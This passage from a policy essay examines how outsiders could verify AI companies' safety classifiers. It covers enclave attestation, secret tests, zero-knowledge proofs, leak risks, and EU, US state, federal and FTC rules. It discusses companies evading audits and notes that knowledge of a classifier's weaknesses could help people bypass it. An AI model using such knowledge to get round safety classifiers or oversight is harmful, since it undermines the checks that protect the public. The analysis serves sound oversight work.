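A company could submit one classifier for the test and run a weaker one in its product. Schnabl and colleagues prevent this by running the live system in an enclave too. The enclave checks the model's fingerprint against a public log of audits and stops if it finds no match. Each answer then comes with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

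An AI company could do the same with a classifier. Every answer or refusal would carry proof that the audited classifier had checked the request. The attestation would also have to cover the code that acts on the classifier's decision, since a company could otherwise run the audited classifier and ignore its decision.

Some of this technology is already in commercial use. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave. Microsoft publishes a policy, which anyone can verify, listing the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). Anthropic has published a design for a similar system. Companies developed these systems mainly to protect model weights and customers' data, but the same kind of attestation could identify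 a classifier.

Every update would produce a new fingerprint, so outsiders would learn of changes even when the published definitions stay the same, as with Anthropic's August biology update. The fingerprint would not show how large a change was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that audit findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A secret test suits this rule because the company never sees the questions, so the auditor can reuse them on the new version.

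### Pilots of secure testing

The first pilot, in 2024, tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset. OpenMined, which makes software for private computation, worked on it with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. Later pilots used larger models.

| Pilot | Model | Test material | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined and partners, 2024 | GPT-2 | Five rows of a biology dataset | Secure enclave |
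| Schnabl and colleagues, June 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B, in compressed form | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Ordinary processors on Amazon's cloud |
| Trask and colleagues, November 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Private prompts from MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute | An Nvidia H100 chip on Google's cloud |

Schnabl and colleagues paid $5.80 to process 100,000 tokens in the enclave, 48 times the $0.12 they paid on a graphics chip without one. The ratio of 21.7 in their introduction compares the graphics chip with ordinary processors outside an enclave, and using the enclave roughly doubled the cost. Even so, 3,000 questions of 200 tokens each would cost only about $35. Speed was a bigger problem, because at 1.84 tokens a second the test would take nearly four days on one machine. A classifier that only reads text should be faster than a model that writes it.

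Newer chips have largely eliminated the extra computation that secure enclaves require. Trask and colleagues put it at under 5% for an H100 enclave, a figure they took from a 2023 Nvidia article and did not measure themselves. They found that legal agreements and code review had become the main obstacle.

Their pilot is the closest so far to a secret test of a commercial product. Google supplied Gemini, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. AVERI's staff then decrypted and judged the answers. The paper shows that the method can run, but it reports no scores, so readers can't use it to judge Gemini's safety.

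The auditor also had to trust Google more than the idea of a secret test suggests. Google's engineers couldn't rebuild the system entirely from open-source components, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code that handled its prompts. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, but in this pilot Google was both the cloud provider and the company under test, and its own service signed and verified the attestation. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that these enclaves aren't designed to withstand someone with physical access to the machine, so users have to trust the cloud provider to guard it. Running the test on another company's cloud would address this problem, but Google would then have to trust a competitor with its model.

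A safety classifier would be easier to test than Gemini because the program could automatically compare the classifier's yes-or-no decisions with the labels, without anyone having to read the outputs.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing their secret inputs. A company could publish a fingerprint of its classifier, run an auditor's question through it, and return the decision with a proof that the fingerprinted classifier made it. The auditor could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. But the auditor couldn't keep the question secret, because the company would have to see it to run it.

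These proofs take a lot of computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. At that speed, proving 3,000 decisions one after another would take 13 and a half days. Checking the proof of that one run took 2.36 seconds.

The same paper presents a much faster method, which reveals some of the model's internal values instead of proving every calculation. It records a run in 5.8 milliseconds and checks the proof in about 12 milliseconds. However, the proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and its security depends on "separability assumptions" instead of the usual cryptographic ones.

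Another approach is to prove each layer of a model separately. *NanoZK* (2026) produces proofs of less than four kilobytes for each part of a layer. However, its complete layers were far smaller than a commercial model's, and the time needed for one component, attention, grows with the model's size.

Proofs can also cover training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how much computation this would take for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. It bases the estimates on the sum of measurements of individual operations on synthetic data, not on training a complete model. A released model's fingerprint only has to be computed once, and later audits can reuse it. A company could use a proof of training to show that it trained a classifier on a particular private dataset, but an auditor would still need to see the data to judge the quality of the labels.

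For now, zero-knowledge proofs are most practical for spot checks. An auditor could record a product's decisions from an ordinary account, choose 50 at random and ask the company for proofs, which would take about five and a half hours to produce at zkLLM's speed. If 10% of the live decisions differed from what the fingerprinted classifier would have decided, the auditor would have a 99.5% chance of picking at least one that the company couldn't prove. At 1%, the chance would be about 40%.

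### Leaks, costs and who gets in

Companies object to deeper access mainly because it could lead to leaks. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk, including stolen models, stolen login details and access that continues after an evaluation ends. The most relevant of these for a classifier is that someone learns how to get past it. Charnock and colleagues accept that an evaluator's notes on a classifier's weaknesses could help attackers, and they recommend giving each evaluator only the access the job requires, for a limited time.

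Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. This reply is good for trade secrets but less convincing for a working attack on a biology classifier, which could do harm whoever leaked it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats how different kinds of access affect theft and misuse as an unanswered research question. The objection is much weaker against a secret test that releases only a few error counts.

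Access also takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard procedures and a single contact person at each company, as in other industries. Secret tests should take less work with repetition, since the two sides can reuse their contract and much of the approved code. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, and at the highest an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally impossible for now.

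An enclave cannot stop a company from choosing which auditors to admit. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers could favour research that suited their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. They proposed that an independent body select the researchers and authorise their access. Researchers at Stanford proposed a weaker version, in which a review board would recommend projects but the developer would make the final decision. Harrington and Vermeulen thought legislation might be necessary, like the EU law that already provides for research on large online platforms.

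Other proposals would base access on trust or professional standing. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US government agency NTIA, cites a suggestion that a research interface give more access to people who have earned more trust. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation system for auditors, with an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. This would give auditors a reason to be strict even when a company would prefer leniency.

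Accreditation could also shut out small or critical groups. Hurel and colleagues quote a warning that overly strict access policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research". An independent body could reduce this risk by matching its vetting to the danger of the access requested. A university group that wanted only error rates could run a secret test after light vetting, because it would never see the classifier. Anyone who asked to read the biology training data would need much stricter vetting.

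## What regulators can require

A company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily, but a regulator with legal powers can require it to answer questions and, under some laws, fine it for misleading answers. None of the laws and agreements described here sets a minimum detection rate for a safety classifier. They were written mostly with the main model or social media in mind, so how far each applies to a classifier is partly a matter of interpretation.

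| Regime | Classifier's data | Error rates | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Regulator, if it needs them to assess compliance | Regulator, on the same condition | Regulator, and sometimes the public in summary |
| EU Digital Services Act | Regulator, auditors and vetted researchers | Public | Public |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No routine access | Only what the company puts in its summaries | Public |
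| White House Accord | An auditor whom the company hires | The same auditor | No fixed duty to publish |
| Federal testing framework | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### What the EU's AI Office can ask for

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models. Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable ones, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

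Article 91 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows the Commission to request the documents the Act requires providers to draw up, plus "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. The article doesn't mention classifiers. But if a company relies on a biology classifier to keep a systemic risk acceptable, the AI Office can hardly judge whether it does so without knowing how many harmful requests get through. The office would therefore have good grounds to ask for the detection rate, the test items and the labelling rules.

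Those grounds are weaker for other categories. The code of practice that accompanies the Act names four systemic risks that companies must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's "bio" and "cyber" categories fit that list well, but a hate classifier probably doesn't, and "reasoning_extraction" mainly protects the company's own technology.

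A figure a company gives in reply to such a request deserves more trust than the same figure in a system card. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that providers face fines if they fail to respond or send incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under Article 92 of the same European Commission text, the AI Office can test the model itself if the documents aren't enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Before asking for access, it may question the provider about its internal testing and its "internal safeguards for preventing systemic risks", which plainly include a safety classifier.

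The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says that access can include model weights, source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the Commission's access, which would make it much harder for the provider to study the test questions or give the tester special treatment. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, which could complicate the appointment of an evaluator that has just worked inside an AI company.

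However, the regulation gives access to "the general-purpose AI model", and a company could argue that a separate classifier is a different model. The Commission could answer that hosting infrastructure and employee-level access are on the list, and that providers may not impose constraints that materially impede an evaluation. Anthropic would find it harder to argue that its newer system is separate from the main model, because the system's first stage reads that model's internal activity.

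Enforcement has begun, mostly through written requests. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional Article 55 questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mätzler's firm represents such providers.) In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and classifiers are a small part of its work.

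The public may learn little from what regulators require. The Commission is not allowed to disclose business secrets that it obtains in formal proceedings. It could therefore know, for example, that a classifier misses 40% of harmful requests in one category, while customers still have only the category's name.

### The code of practice and outside evaluators

Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, commits signatories to give the AI Office their complete, unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

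The code lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a safety mitigation, so a signatory that relies on a classifier has to describe it to the AI Office. Signatories also have to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation, and more on request. Five samples can show what a test looks like, but they are nearly useless for checking an error rate. If the classifier handled all five correctly, its true error rate on that test could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

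The code also requires independent outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the rule and its two exceptions: a company doesn't need them if its model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. Examples of adequate access include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. These examples all concern the model, not the classifier's training or test set.

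### Why the public training summary leaves classifiers out

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content, but this requirement almost certainly doesn't solve the problem of secret classifier data.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says that the summary should cover every stage of training "the general-purpose AI model", including alignment and fine-tuning. It does not mention separate classifiers. A model that only returns a harm score is not general-purpose in any ordinary sense, so the summary does not have to cover its training examples unless the company also used them to teach its main model to refuse.

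Even then, readers would learn very little, because the template doesn't require details of individual items or the exact mix of sources. For synthetic data, which is what Anthropic's constitution method produces, a provider mainly has to name or describe the model that generated it. In its summary, a provider could disclose that a Claude model wrote some of the training text without revealing any rule about which chemistry questions count as harmful.

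According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their legal rights. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish one.

### The Digital Services Act as a model

The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines, requires companies to publish more about error rates than the AI Act does. Under Article 15, companies must report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of the automated tools they use to moderate content. Article 42 requires the largest services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. Anthropic's June system card did not break down figures by language for its cyber classifiers.

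A rule that requires platforms to report an error rate also needs to define it. Otherwise, a platform could count only removals reversed on appeal and leave out the harmful posts it never caught.

The Act covers search engines and services that carry users' content to others, so it is less clear how far it applies to chatbots. A chatbot that searches the web is the most likely to fall under it. For most of the classifiers discussed here, the Act is more useful as an example of what a law could require.

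The EU's Digital Services Act provides for two kinds of outside scrutiny. Under Article 37, the largest services must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. The services publish the audit report but can remove confidential parts, while regulators get the full version. Under Article 40, researchers can apply to a national regulator for internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. The platform can object on grounds of security or trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide the data. The regulator decides whether to grant access, whereas AI companies make that decision in the access programmes they run themselves.

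The Act's public database of moderation decisions is the closest existing parallel to a harm taxonomy published with numbers. Each time a platform removes or restricts a post, it must send the Commission a short statement of reasons, including a category from a standard list and whether automation was involved. Anyone can search and count these statements.

*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2024) analysed 156 million moderation decisions that platforms reported over two months. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. Most platforms relied mainly on automation, while X reported using none. One of the most common reasons platforms gave for their decisions was that content fell outside the "scope" of their service, a catch-all much like Anthropic's "general_harms".

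The 350-fold gap has the same ambiguity as a trigger rate. TikTok might have more prohibited content, stricter rules or more sensitive classifiers, or it might count decisions differently. Outsiders can't tell which from the database because it contains only what the platforms acted on, and they have no way to sample the posts left alone. The statements also don't include the removed posts, so readers can't check whether a post belonged in its category.

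Outsiders can, however, look for contradictions. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared 353 million statements by eight social media platforms, from the database's first 100 days, with the platforms' own transparency reports. They concluded that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies at X. If Anthropic had to file a similar record for each refusal, outsiders could see at once when refusals in a category fell by 85%, but not whether detection had fallen too.

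### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators.

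This law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving the model. The company therefore has to explain how it reduces the danger of biological weapons or major cyberattacks, and its classifiers will often be part of the explanation. It does not have to publish their thresholds, test sets or error rates. It can also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, as long as it describes what it removed, explains why to the extent those concerns allow, and keeps the full version for five years, which helps future investigators more than current readers.

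In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act than the one that became law. It would have required developers to keep records of their safety tests detailed enough for third parties to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, instead of California's usual 15 days, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

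A record-keeping rule like the original would suit classifiers well because it would let an investigator repeat the company's test on the same items, even if the public never saw them.

### Federal promises

The heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The controls must address cyber, biological and chemical threats, so classifiers for those subjects should be within an auditor's scope. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

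*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies set. By 31 December, each company should have hired an external auditor, formed an internal safety team and announced a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

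Because of the order of these deadlines, an auditor may start work before there is a standard to audit against. The standards are also internal, so a company that requires its biology classifier to catch 99% of a difficult test set and one that requires 80% of an easy set could both pass. If the auditors reported only that "the controls operate as intended," readers wouldn't see the difference. The public could learn more from the two standards than from the two verdicts, but the published commitments don't include releasing either.

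The federal testing framework is even more opaque. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a process in which developers voluntarily give the government early access to their models for up to 30 days (A&O Shearman, *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*). In August the White House went through the resulting framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and its threshold is classified, according to the blogger Goryachev (2026) in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November that the details were still secret.

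Government testers may well be examining classifiers, as they did at Anthropic in 2025. But outsiders don't know which safeguards they test, what result would count as a failure or what happens after one. A customer would therefore learn almost nothing about a classifier's error rates from a company's statement that it "completed federal testing."

### When a published category becomes a legal promise

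A taxonomy can have legal consequences even if no statute requires it, because companies may not deceive their customers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. The company also needs a reasonable basis for objective claims about performance before it makes them.

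The FTC has already applied these rules to a classifier. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose text. Workado had also claimed to use a wide range of training material, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model's training suited it only to academic writing.

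A case based on Anthropic's table of refusal categories would be much weaker, because Anthropic doesn't promise any particular accuracy in it. The company's claim about billing is a stronger basis. Anthropic charges for early refusals in three categories and says it does so because its false-positive rates are lowest there. This claim is specific and dated, and it affects what customers pay.

To test Anthropic's claim, an investigator would need the false-positive rate for every category, the definition of a false positive behind each rate, and the test results Anthropic had when it made the claim. Customers have none of these. They could send harmless questions in each category and show that biology questions get blocked far more often than cyber ones, but Anthropic could reply that it blocks many harmless biology questions on purpose. Such a test would justify an investigation but would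 not prove the case. The FTC can then compel Anthropic to hand over documents, which no customer can do before filing a lawsuit.

The strength of outside evidence also depends on the gap between the advertised and true miss rates. If a company advertises a miss rate of at most 1% and the true rate is 3%, a tester with 300 suitable harmful items would have about an 80% chance of finding seven or more misses, enough to contradict the claim at the usual 5% significance level. The company would then probably argue that the items weren't typical of its traffic or that some weren't really harmful. Published definitions with worked examples would make this defence harder. This is one reason for regulators to want such definitions and for company lawyers to prefer vague ones.

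The hidden safeguard of June 2026 shows how a regulator and a company might argue over an omission. In its launch post, Anthropic told users that they would be informed whenever a fallback occurred, but its system card described another safeguard that they would not see. A regulator could say that customers reasonably took the post to cover every safeguard, and that a disclosure on page 13 of a long technical document did not correct that impression. Anthropic could say that its promise covered only the three areas named in the post, and that it disclosed the other safeguard the same day. Either side might win, but Anthropic has since promised visible fallbacks, so it would have no comparable defence if it did the same again.

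A more specific California law, SB 53, prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. The law could apply to a claim about a classifier for biological weapons, but probably not to a claim about one for hate speech or rival AI models.

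### Should companies have to hand over their test data?

A regulator that receives only an error rate has to trust the company's choice of items and labels. With the test data, it could check both. If it relabeled a random sample of 200 items and disagreed with the company about 10, the rate of disputed labels across the whole set would probably be between 2% and 9%, which would make a claimed miss rate of 1% hard to trust. The regulator could also check whether the harmful items include realistic attempts at evasion, and could rerun the test after the company updates the classifier.

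Requiring companies to give regulators their test sets raises a security concern, at least for subjects such as biology. Regulators can be hacked, and each extra copy of a dangerous test set adds to the risk, so officials might have to inspect the most dangerous items on the company's premises. This concern does not justify withholding a harassment test set from a regulator that is bound by confidentiality.

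Forcing companies to disclose their tests could also make the tests worse. A company that has to hand over every difficult test might write fewer of them to avoid embarrassing results. It could also keep an easy set for the regulator and use a harder one informally. A duty to disclose existing data therefore works poorly without a duty to test, and the regulator would still need its own harmful and harmless items that the company has never seen. For biology, the regulator could commission these items from the few experts able to write them and run the tests in a secure enclave.

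Regulators have a stronger case for requiring companies to publish error rates than for requiring them to publish test questions. Error rates and a description of the test don't reveal dangerous questions, and a regulator could give a company a short time to fix a weak category before publishing. The Digital Services Act already requires social media companies to publish accuracy figures for their moderation tools, and there seems to be little reason to require less disclosure from companies whose classifiers guard against biological weapons.
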